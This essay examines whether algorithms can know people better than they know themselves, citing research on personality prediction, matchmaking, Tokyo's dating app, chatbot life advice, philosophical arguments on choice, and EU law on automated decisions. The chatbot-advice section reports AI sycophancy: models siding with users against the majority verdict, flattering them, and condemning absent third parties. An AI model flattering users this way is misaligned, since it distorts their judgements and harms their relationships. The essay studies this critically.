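The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from Facebook. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used data on 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model estimated the volunteers' personalities from their Likes (clicks that show approval of a page or post), and their Facebook friends judged them on a questionnaire. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores,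 compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship).

According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed ten Facebook Likes to judge a person's personality more accurately than a work colleague did, 70 to do better than a friend or roommate, 150 to do better than a parent or sibling, and 300 to do better than a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to do better than a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

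However, the study measured accuracy against each volunteer's own questionnaire. If a volunteer described himself as shy and the model rated him outgoing, the study counted the model as wrong. The comparison could therefore show that a model rates someone's personality more accurately than his friends do, but not more accurately than he does himself.

Youyou and colleagues also used the computer's personality judgements to predict things such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health. For some of these, the computer's judgements worked better than the volunteers' own personality scores. This is the best support for Harari in the study, but it compares the computer's judgements with a questionnaire, not with everything a person knows about himself, such as which drugs he takes.

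### Language models that imitate individuals

Language models can work from much richer material. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) revise the interview study that Earp and colleagues cited in support of predicting patients' wishes, and report results with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model each person's interview transcript, their survey answers, or both, and asked it to answer other questions from a large social survey as that person would.

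| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| A smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions, given both | 75.2% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

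People were still the best guide to their own answers, though only slightly, and a better model may close the gap. Most of these questions were about opinions and circumstances, but participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help predict choices in these games, and no version of Claude clearly did better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players were too rational, choosing the most profitable option more often than real people did.

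A test of "digital twins", which are language models given a lot of information about one person, was more discouraging. The twins' developers had earlier reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20.

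Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that their questions were more closely related to what people had already told the interviewer. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about another four in ten. A woman's reaction to a man she has never met is much less closely related to anything she has told an interviewer.

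### Who will like whom

Speed dating is a convenient way to study that reaction because everyone meets many people in one evening. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) analysed two series of speed-dating events with 350 students in total. The students first answered questions about more than 100 traits and preferences, including their personality, values and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each had about twelve four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex and rated their desire for each partner on a scale from 1 to 9.

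Joel and colleagues split each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5, and a woman gives one man an 8. If she typically rates men 1 point above average, and women on average rate this man 0.5 above average, her expected rating for him is 6.5. The other 1.5 points are her particular desire for him. They then used machine learning to predict each part from the questionnaires.

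| Part of the rating | Share of all variation in ratings | How much of that part the questionnaires predicted |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires dates in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much dates desire that person in general | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| How much a person desires one particular date, beyond both of these | 31–36% | About none |

Most of the remaining variation was measurement error. People who considered themselves attractive turned out to be popular, and people who expected to be choosy were choosy. But the models of one person's particular desire for another mostly did slightly worse than guessing the average for every couple.

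This could mean the method was too weak to find the pattern. Joel and colleagues tested this by generating artificial data in which desire depended on combinations of the two people's traits, and the same method detected those combinations. They also showed that what students reported right after a date, above all a feeling of chemistry, predicted 16% to 29% of particular desire. This second check is less convincing, because feeling chemistry with someone is almost the same as desiring them.

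The students were nearly all about 20 and at university, which removed some of the most obvious reasons why people don't suit each other. Among people of all ages and religions, a questionnaire would surely predict some of who likes whom, though AI isn't needed to predict that most 20-year-olds would rather not date 40-year-olds. Four minutes is also very short. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a longer study by Eastwick and colleagues, who tracked how 208 single people felt about 1,065 potential partners over seven months. Again, participants' views of a particular person predicted their romantic interest better than the participants' own traits did.

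### Why a matchmaker needs the missing part

Knowing who is popular helps one person looking for a date much more than it helps a service that has to find partners for everybody. In this invented example, Ruth is choosy and Clara is not, while Ben is popular and David is not. Each number measures how much a woman would desire a man.

| | Ben | David |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 2 |
| Clara | 8 | 4 |

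The total is 10 whether the service pairs Ruth with Ben and Clara with David or swaps the men. With any number of people, if everyone gets a partner and ratings depend only on choosiness and popularity, rearranging the couples cannot raise the total. The service can give Clara a better match, but only at Ruth's expense. Suppose, however, that Ruth would particularly like David and rate him 5 instead of 2. Pairing them would raise the total to 13. Only this particular desire lets a matchmaker make people better off overall, and the questionnaires could not predict it.

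Even a slight ability to predict compatibility would be useful, because an app can search through so many people. If a compatibility score had a correlation of just 0.1 with how well two people suit each other, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would typically suit the user better than about 63% of the others. When Joel and colleagues applied the models from their first series of dates to the second, the models' predictions had correlations with particular desire of −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women. But 350 students are too few to rule out many tiny effects, and the researchers suggest that finding them might take many thousands of people, as it did in genetics.

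### What happy couples report

How much two people desire each other after four minutes together is a poor proxy for how good their marriage would be. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 studies that followed 11,196 couples for an average of 14 months. People's answers about their relationship predicted up to 45% of the variation in its quality at the start of a study and up to 18% at the end. Their answers about themselves predicted up to 21% at the start and up to 12% at the end.

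The best predictors were whether people thought their partner was committed, how much they appreciated their partner, how satisfied they were with their sex life, whether they thought their partner was satisfied, and how often the couple fought. A matchmaker can't use any of these, because they describe a relationship the couple hasn't started yet.

Before a relationship begins, a matchmaker has only the two people's traits to go on. The woman's own traits help predict how happy she will be, since people who are depressed or insecure about relationships tend to be less happy in them. But she brings those traits to every possible marriage, so they don't help her choose between two men. The men's traits might help, but reports from a person's partner predicted only a quarter to a half as much as the person's own reports. Once the model included her own view of the relationship, his reports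 and both people's traits added almost nothing.

The choice of spouse may still matter a great deal. A husband's kindness may have its effect by making his wife appreciative. It would then matter even though it adds nothing to a model that already includes her appreciation. The couples had also chosen each other before the researchers met them, so the data leave out most of the pairs who would quickly have been miserable together.

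The 45% figure is also partly circular. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, gave 3,439 people a wide range of common questionnaires about relationships and found that one overall feeling about the relationship accounted for most of what the answers had in common. A woman who can't remember how often her husband hugged her this week may reason that she is happy, so it must have been often. Some of the apparent success in predicting satisfaction therefore comes from measuring satisfaction twice.

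The 2020 analysis could predict only about 2% of the variation in whether a relationship got better or worse. This is the most important result for anyone about to marry, because most couples are happy on their wedding day and want to know whether that will last. Harari's test, whether people regret their choice ten years later, also depends mainly on how the relationship changes.

### What more data could change

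Other attempts to predict people's lives have also had little success. In 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how American children were doing at 15 from data collected between birth and age nine. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams competed. They had nearly 13,000 facts about each child. The best prediction of school grades explained 19% of the variation, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller than that from guessing the average for every child. Predictions of the other five outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job, were also poor.

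Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last data the teams could use, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. Charles got unusually bad grades in the one term that counted because he was taking his online classes in the basement and playing video games.

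Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

average squared error = variation among people who look identical to the system + squared error in its estimate of their average.

They call these irreducible error and learning error. Suppose couples rate their marriages from 0 to 100 after ten years, and the ratings have a variance of 400, so that guessing the average misses by about 20 points. Suppose also that couples who look identical to the system on their wedding day still differ with a variance of 340, and that the system's estimates of their averages add another 20. It will then miss by √360, or about 19 points. Training it on millions more couples could remove the 20, but it would still miss by more than 18. (The numbers are invented.)

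To do better than that, the system needs different information, and here Harari has a reasonable case. Nearly all the research on couples used questionnaires, whereas an app could read people's messages, or record their voices and heart rates on a first date. Richer data sometimes helps a lot. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models reading essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Something similar may be possible for attraction. But much of the useful information appears only when two people meet, and by then they have it too, in the form of first impressions that help predict whether they later date (*Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating*).

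Data collected before a wedding cannot include what happens after it. A system may estimate that a man has a 10% chance of losing his job in the next five years, but the data cannot show whether he will lose it or how he would then treat his wife. What happens also depends partly on the choices people make. A couple who decide to stay committed through a bad year may have a good marriage because they decided to, and a woman who becomes a mother or moves to her husband's country may come to want different things from life. Even if an algorithm could describe her more accurately than she could describe herself, it could not fully determine whom she should marry, because her choice will partly shape who she becomes.

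That argument applies to the woman as much as to the algorithm, since she can't foresee these things either. It is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know, but not a reason to think she would choose better alone.

### Tokyo's matchmaking app

Governments have started to offer algorithmic matchmaking. Tokyo's city government launched an app, Tokyo Enmusubi, in September 2024, after a survey found that about 70% of people interested in marriage were not actively looking for a partner. Applicants must prove they are single and pass an online interview. The Straits Times' *Tokyo government dating app achieves 265 marriages* reports that by the end of June 2026 the app had 16,000 members, out of about 36,000 applicants, and that 760 couples were in serious relationships and 265 had married. According to News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking*, the city has budgeted about 700 million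 yen for matchmaking in the 2026 fiscal year, including events such as zoo visits, more than double the year before.

The app introduces people and rates their compatibility, and they decide whether to meet and whether to marry. It therefore filters candidates and gives advice, as do most commercial dating apps, which also learn from the profiles that users accept and reject. tportal's *AI pronašao ljubav za stotine Japanaca* reports that a user who calls himself Skytree told the city that his rating with his girlfriend was perfect. Digital Trends' *Tokyo lets AI play matchmaker* (2026) quotes him as saying that a high rating gives "the encouragement you need" to meet someone.

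Encouragement could explain the app's success even if the ratings were meaningless. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid admitted that it had told some poorly matched users they were good matches, and that these users then sent each other more messages. Tokyo's interview also selects people who are serious about marrying, many of whom would have found someone without the app. The city's figures have no comparison group, and they count marriages, all less than two years old, without measuring how good they are.

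There is also little evidence from elsewhere that algorithms produce better marriages. In 2013, John Cacioppo and colleagues found in a large American survey that marriages begun online were slightly happier and less likely to have ended than those begun offline. But the dating company eHarmony paid for the research, the couples had chosen for themselves where to look for a partner, and the survey compared meeting places rather than algorithms. Validating a compatibility score would require measuring people before they met and following them into an established relationship, and in 2017 Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

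Tokyo could test its app's compatibility score fairly cheaply. For half of its members, the app could choose introductions by score. For the rest, it could choose at random among people who met their basic requirements, such as age and wanting children. Nobody would see a score, so couples could not be encouraged by a high one. If couples from the scored half were more often together and happy five years later, that would show that the score works.

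For the trial, the city would also have to say what it wants the app to achieve. It built the app to raise the birth rate, while a member presumably wants a happy marriage. A dating company wants to earn money from subscribers, and it loses two of them whenever a match succeeds. These aims often overlap, but a score that favoured couples likely to have three children would differ from one that favoured couples likely to enjoy each other's company.

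### When families choose

In much of the world, parents have long chosen their children's spouses or had a large say in the choice, though Harari writes as though individuals have normally made it themselves. An algorithm that chose spouses would be doing what parents and matchmakers have long done.

Research on arranged marriages does not show that people choose much better or much worse for themselves than others choose for them. In a 1990 study of women in Chengdu, China, Xu Xiaohe and Martin Whyte found that those who had chosen their own husbands were more satisfied than those in arranged marriages. Pamela Regan and colleagues found no difference in love or satisfaction between the two kinds of marriage in a small 2012 study of Indian Americans. Neither study randomly assigned people to a kind of marriage, and the two groups may have expected different things from a spouse, so the studies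 can't settle which method is better. They do suggest that a marriage can go well when somebody else picked the partner, which fits the evidence that much depends on the relationship afterwards.

"Arranged marriage" covers very different practices. In many families today, parents suggest candidates, and the son or daughter meets them and may refuse. This is close to what Tokyo's app does. At the other extreme, the family decides and the couple has no say. That is a forced marriage, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rules out by requiring the free and full consent of both spouses. If an algorithm replaced the couple's decision, that would be a forced marriage too, even if the match were good, because only the spouses can give consent.

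Few people propose letting AI decide whom someone marries, so the realistic worry is about its suggestions. Parents have interests of their own, such as property, religion or caste, and can put heavy pressure on a daughter to agree by crying or cutting her out of a will, which an app will not do. But parents also know her in ways that a profile doesn't capture. Unlike a dating company, they have a personal stake in how the marriage turns out, because they have to live with the son-in-law they choose and may help with money or childcare if the marriage runs into trouble.

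A daughter whose parents are looking for a husband for her can ask why they keep introducing her to engineers, and tell them to stop. The user of a matchmaking app sees only the people it selects, so she can't tell whether it ruled out a man she would have liked.

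## Asking a chatbot how to live

A matchmaking app suggests men a woman might meet. If she marries one of them, she can ask a general chatbot whether to leave him, have a child, change career or stop speaking to her mother. These questions test Harari's last two premises: that it is reasonable to follow whoever knows better, and that people who see that this works hand over more of their decisions and lose the skill of deciding.

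### How many people ask, and how many follow the advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot in March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, the researchers found about 38,000, or 6%, in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about work, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. Fewer than one conversation in 100 was therefore a request for guidance about a relationship. But Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports an earlier Anthropic study which found that users who wanted interpersonal advice were often at a turning point in their career, personal growth or love life.

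Estimates that count people are higher than those that count conversations, because someone who mostly uses a chatbot for work may still ask it about her marriage once. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

Many people also act on the answers. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared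 with 60% of the control group. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

They were no better off, as far as the researchers could measure. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. Giving the model personal details about the user made people a little more likely to follow its advice (78% compared with 74%) and slightly improved their well-being, but not beyond the control group's.

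This supports only half of premise 4. People readily followed the advice, but not because they had seen it work, since it didn't measurably help. The trial also provides little evidence about the largest decisions. Most of the problems were fairly minor, three weeks is too short to get divorced, and someone who already meant to see a doctor would count as having followed advice to see one.

### What users hand over

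Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that chatbot users were giving up their own judgement. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

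Value judgements are the closest to Harari's concern. Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation could distort a user's value judgements when she delegates moral judgements, or the understanding of her own values, to the AI. They distinguish four levels.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user work out her own values and offers several points of view |
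| Mild | She sometimes asks for its opinion on a question of values but keeps the last word |
| Moderate | She regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it, for example by saying she trusts only its ethical guidance |

Severe cases of each of the three kinds of distortion occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users asked who was right in a quarrel, or whether a partner was manipulating them. The model often judged a person it had never heard from, using words such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected.

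These figures measure a risk of harm, because the researchers couldn't see what a user valued or what she did afterwards. In about one conversation in 5,500, they found signs that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report regret. The ratings are also rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

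Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. People may be handing over more and more, as Harari predicted, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

They also disagree with Harari about lost skills. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, they write, but no power over her life. The loss matters only if she needs the skill to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on them. By this standard, Harari's driver who no longer knows her own city has lost little, while a woman who can't tell whether her husband treats her badly without asking a chatbot has lost a great deal. None of these studies followed people long enough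 to show whether they lose that kind of judgment.

### Models that take the user's side

When a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to cut off her mother, it has only her account to go on, whereas a friend may also know the mother. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Models that disagree with readers this often are probably flattering people, although Reddit voters are not moral authorities and had also heard only one side.

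Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people to find out whether this matters. In the more realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

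Every participant talked to one of the two models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of the second model talking people out of their grievances. It also measured people's intentions without checking who apologised. Still, someone who spent 20 minutes arguing with their mother on the phone would at least hear her side.

People rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it. Sharma and colleagues found similarly that, in real use, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites an experiment in which people found language models' answers to moral quandaries more trustworthy than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column.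 The models' answers may have been very good, but people's trust is weak evidence of that if people also trust a model more when it flatters them.

This is a practical problem for premise 3, because a person can follow whoever knows better only if she can tell who that is. As with a marriage, the daughter will never find out how the other choice would have gone, so she may judge the advice by how sensible it sounded. It will sound most sensible to her when it agrees with what she already thinks.

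Sycophancy is at least partly fixable. Anthropic's automatic classifier found it in 9% of all guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships, which made up about a third of the sycophantic conversations. It was also twice as common when users pushed back against the model's first answer (18% compared with 9%). The company trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which users push back, and Claude Opus 4.7 then gave in about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Other things had changed between the two models, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team could make a model more critical just by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute".

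An honest model would remove this objection to asking a chatbot about one's mother. It would still have heard only one side.

### Moral advice with reasons

Users can change their minds without being flattered. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room had. The researchers, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 trolley-style moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of them, participants first heard an answer that went against what most people consider right.

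One group heard it from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. A second group heard it from what they believed was an AI, and a third heard the AI add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group heard nothing. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, so the experiment tested how people react to what they think is a machine's opinion, not how persuasive a real model is.

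On an index where a lower number means more conformity, the group that heard the actors scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI with reasons 1.23, and the group that heard the AI without reasons 1.56. The difference between the first two was not significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, this doesn't prove that the actors and the AI with reasons were equally influential. Giving reasons clearly made the AI more influential.

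Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the group with the actors, 56% of the written answers differed from the spoken ones, so people were often just going along with the others. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6% differed. These people seem to have changed their minds, and some told interviewers afterwards that the decision had been entirely their own.

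The actors gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people yield to machines in particular or simply find an argument more convincing than unexplained opinions, which would be to their credit. A further group that heard the AI's reasons from a person would have settled this. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, offers some support for the second explanation. It cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

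### Paul's argument from transformative experience

Suppose a chatbot is honest, gives good reasons and predicts people's lives better than anyone now can. Two philosophers have argued that some choices would still be beyond it. L. A. Paul made the first argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using having a child as one of her main examples. Applied to an adviser, her argument is roughly as follows.

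1. A prediction can settle what a woman should choose only by showing which option best fits her preferences.
2. Until she has a child, she can't know what having one will be like for her.
3. Having a child may also change what she values, so that she would rank the options differently afterwards.
4. Before she chooses, she has no settled preference about which of the two rankings should count.

Therefore, no prediction can settle whether she should have a child. Better data wouldn't help, even if a perfect model could predict how good her life would be with and without a child, from 0 to 100, by the values she has now and by those she would have as a mother.

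| | By her present values | By the values she would have as a mother |
|---|---|---|
| Life with a child | 50 | 85 |
| Life without a child | 70 | 40 |

If she stays childless, she will be glad she did, and if she has a child, she will be glad of that. Although every number in the table is correct, she can't tell from it what she should do. Averaging the columns would favour having the child, by 67.5 to 55, but this assumes that a self who may never exist should count equally.

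The usual reply is that other people have had children, and their testimony is evidence. A woman can learn that most parents like her are glad they had children without knowing what parenthood feels like, just as she can know that being eaten by a shark is bad without experiencing it. A language model has been trained on far more such testimony than any friend could offer, but people who write about parenthood online are not a random sample of parents.

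Paul answers by imagining an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but they now have vampires' tastes. Similarly, parents' testimony fills in the right-hand column of the table without showing how much that column should count. This is a good answer when the columns disagree, but testimony can settle the question when they agree, because a woman who would be miserable as a mother by both standards has an excellent reason not to become one. Premise 4 is also false of many people. Someone who has always wanted to be a mother and welcomes the ways it would change her already has a view about which values should count.

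Paul's argument covers fewer choices than it first seems to, though it may well cover the hardest ones. Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice should ask herself whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. A chatbot can ask her this question, and might do it well. But if it answered for her, it would be reporting a preference she hasn't formed yet.

### Chang's argument from commitment

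Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from choices in which the chooser may fully understand both options. Suppose a solicitor is wondering whether to retrain as a teacher, and neither career seems better to her. If they were equal, a pay rise of £500 at the law firm would make her choose law. It doesn't, so they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her argument about commitment, which she developed in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and other papers, runs as follows.

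1. Some important options are on a par.
2. When they are, the reasons that the facts provide don't determine which to choose.
3. A person can then commit herself to one option, and in doing so give herself a new reason to choose it.
4. Nobody can make that commitment for someone else.

The solicitor who commits herself to teaching makes it true that she, in particular, has most reason to teach. An adviser could know everything about her and both careers without finding that reason, because it doesn't exist until she commits.

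One objection to premise 1 is that one career is better and the solicitor just doesn't know which. If her uncertainty is equivalent to thousands of pounds a year, £500 won't settle the choice for her. Chang replies with cases where ignorance seems unlikely, such as comparing the taste of a cup of coffee with that of a cup of tea. A drinker can know exactly how much she likes both and still not find that a slightly better coffee beats the tea. This makes parity plausible for drinks, but ignorance about careers is so common that a person who feels torn can rarely be sure whether her options are on a par or she just doesn't know which is better. If she doesn't know, a well-informed chatbot could help.

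Premise 3 also looks suspicious, because people can't normally create reasons by deciding to have them. A man can't make it reasonable to drink bleach by committing to it. Chang's view doesn't imply that he can, since it says commitment creates reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the choice.

The best reply to Chang's argument is that its four premises, even if true, rule out very little. The solicitor can ask a chatbot to pick, get the answer "teaching", and commit herself to teaching. The chatbot has made the decision in Moor's narrow sense of selecting an option, but the commitment is hers. People often adopt advice as their own, and a career that a grandmother suggested can become a vocation. Chang's argument therefore rules out replacement, in which the choice takes effect without the chooser's involvement, but allows almost any amount of advice.

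It does require that she adopt the advice, which involves more than acting on it. The users who sent the AI's messages and then felt that someone else had written them had acted on its advice without adopting it. Feeling that a decision is one's own isn't enough either, because some people in the Sberbank experiment felt that way about answers a recording had led them to. A better test would be whether a person still stands by the choice after learning how the advice came about. Venerina and colleagues told their participants that the AI was fake, and could have run this test by then giving them the same dilemmas again.

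### Levitt's coin

If the solicitor only needs something to pick for her, a coin would do. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports an experiment in which thousands of people tried this. Steven Levitt, a University of Chicago economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website in January 2013 for people who couldn't make up their minds. Users chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. More than half the users opted for the best of three tosses. Levitt surveyed users two and six months later, along with a friend or relative if they had named one.

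The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 415 about having a child. On ten questions that independent raters considered important, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails.

Simply comparing people who changed with people who didn't would be misleading, because they may have differed to begin with. But chance alone decided who got heads, so Levitt could estimate the effect of a change on the people whom the coin had swayed:

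effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

For the important questions, the result at six months was 2.15 points on a scale from 1 to 10. This implies that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier than people who got tails, since 0.24 ÷ 0.112 is roughly 2.15. The two-month results showed no clear effect on happiness. The table gives the six-month results, with 95% ranges calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

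| Question | How much heads raised the chance of a change | Effect of the change on happiness | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 11 points | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit my job | 7 points | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Break up | 16 points | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Go back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Have a child | 19 points | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.1 |
| All less important questions | 30 points | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

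The figure for quitting a job is too large to believe, since it would take someone from a 5 to beyond the top of the scale. The coin toss changed few of these people's decisions, which makes the estimate very imprecise. The result for having a child is almost meaningless, because even a couple who conceived on the day of the toss would not have had a baby six months later. The study therefore can't test Paul's argument on her own example.

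Levitt's volunteers were also unusual. They were mostly young, educated male fans of his work who liked the idea of letting a coin decide. Many dropped out, and the six-month estimate for important questions uses only 2,874 answers. In the working paper, Levitt (2016) used the friends' reports to check for bias and found that people who had obeyed the coin were more likely to reply, which might account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence. He found no sign of a more damaging bias, in which happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, but he still called the results "merely suggestive".

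The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If getting heads raised people's happiness by 0.1 points in some other way, perhaps by making them feel they had permission to leave, dividing by 0.112 would turn that into a spurious effect of 0.9. Major changes plausibly helped these people on average, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

If it is right, following advice can leave people better off even when the adviser knows nothing. The benefit came from heads, which pushed hesitant people to make a change they were too cautious to make on their own. People who obeyed tails missed out on it, so a coin with two heads would have done better. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt likewise recommended choosing change whenever one can't decide.

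This weakens premises 3 and 4 of Harari's argument, which assume that people will see an algorithm's advice work and reasonably conclude that it knows better. A chatbot that told every hesitant user to quit or leave might build an excellent record among people like Levitt's volunteers without knowing anything about them. A sycophantic model that agreed with every complaint about a boyfriend might do nearly as well, but the model would also give the same advice to people who had only had a bad week. Levitt also didn't ask the boyfriends how happy they were.

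The results are also a problem for Chang. If these people's options had been on a par, there would be no obvious reason for one option to leave people happier on average. Some of the volunteers probably had a better option and were stuck because they were afraid. Chang could rightly answer that happiness isn't all that matters in a career or a marriage, but someone who is torn should still consider whether fear is the reason before concluding that their options are on a par.

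The volunteers didn't always follow the coin, either. Across all the questions, only half of those who got heads had made the change two months later. Levitt suggests that some people like to give up control because they expect to regret a choice less if they didn't make it, and a chatbot could offer the same relief. But a coin gives no reasons, so a woman who gets heads and feels dismayed knows that the dismay is her own and can learn from it. A chatbot would probably give her good reasons to quit before she noticed how she felt.

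Researchers could test whether a chatbot's knowledge of its users improves its advice by repeating Levitt's experiment and randomly assigning undecided people to a chatbot, a coin or a fixed recommendation to make the change. To support premise 3, the people assigned to the chatbot would have to fare better than those given the fixed recommendation.

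## A legal right to a human decision

Since 2018, European law has limited when companies and public bodies may let software alone make decisions that people can't ignore, such as refusing a loan. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, by contrast, can ignore the answer. Harari argues that authority moves to algorithms without any law transferring it. The European rule is an attempt to prevent this, and its record gives some idea of how far legislators can succeed.

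### How Article 22 works

The rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. To check whether it protects someone, a lawyer would ask these questions in order.

1. Did software make the decision alone? The article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". European regulators say that routine approval by a person doesn't take a decision outside the rule. The reviewer must consider the relevant facts and have the authority and competence to decide differently.
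2. Does the decision have a legal effect on her, or a similarly significant one? Losing a benefit counts, and so does an automatic refusal of credit or a job application. Targeted advertising usually doesn't.
3. Does an exception apply? There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented.
4. Does she have the required safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards of its own.
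5. Does the decision use sensitive data, such as health records? If so, it also needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The largest penalty for breaking this rule came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, explains that Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The software also removed some drivers permanently for low ratings, with no human involvement. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes Uber as saying that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal. The ruling came six years after more than 170 drivers brought the complaint in 2020, although a suspension stops a driver earning the same day.

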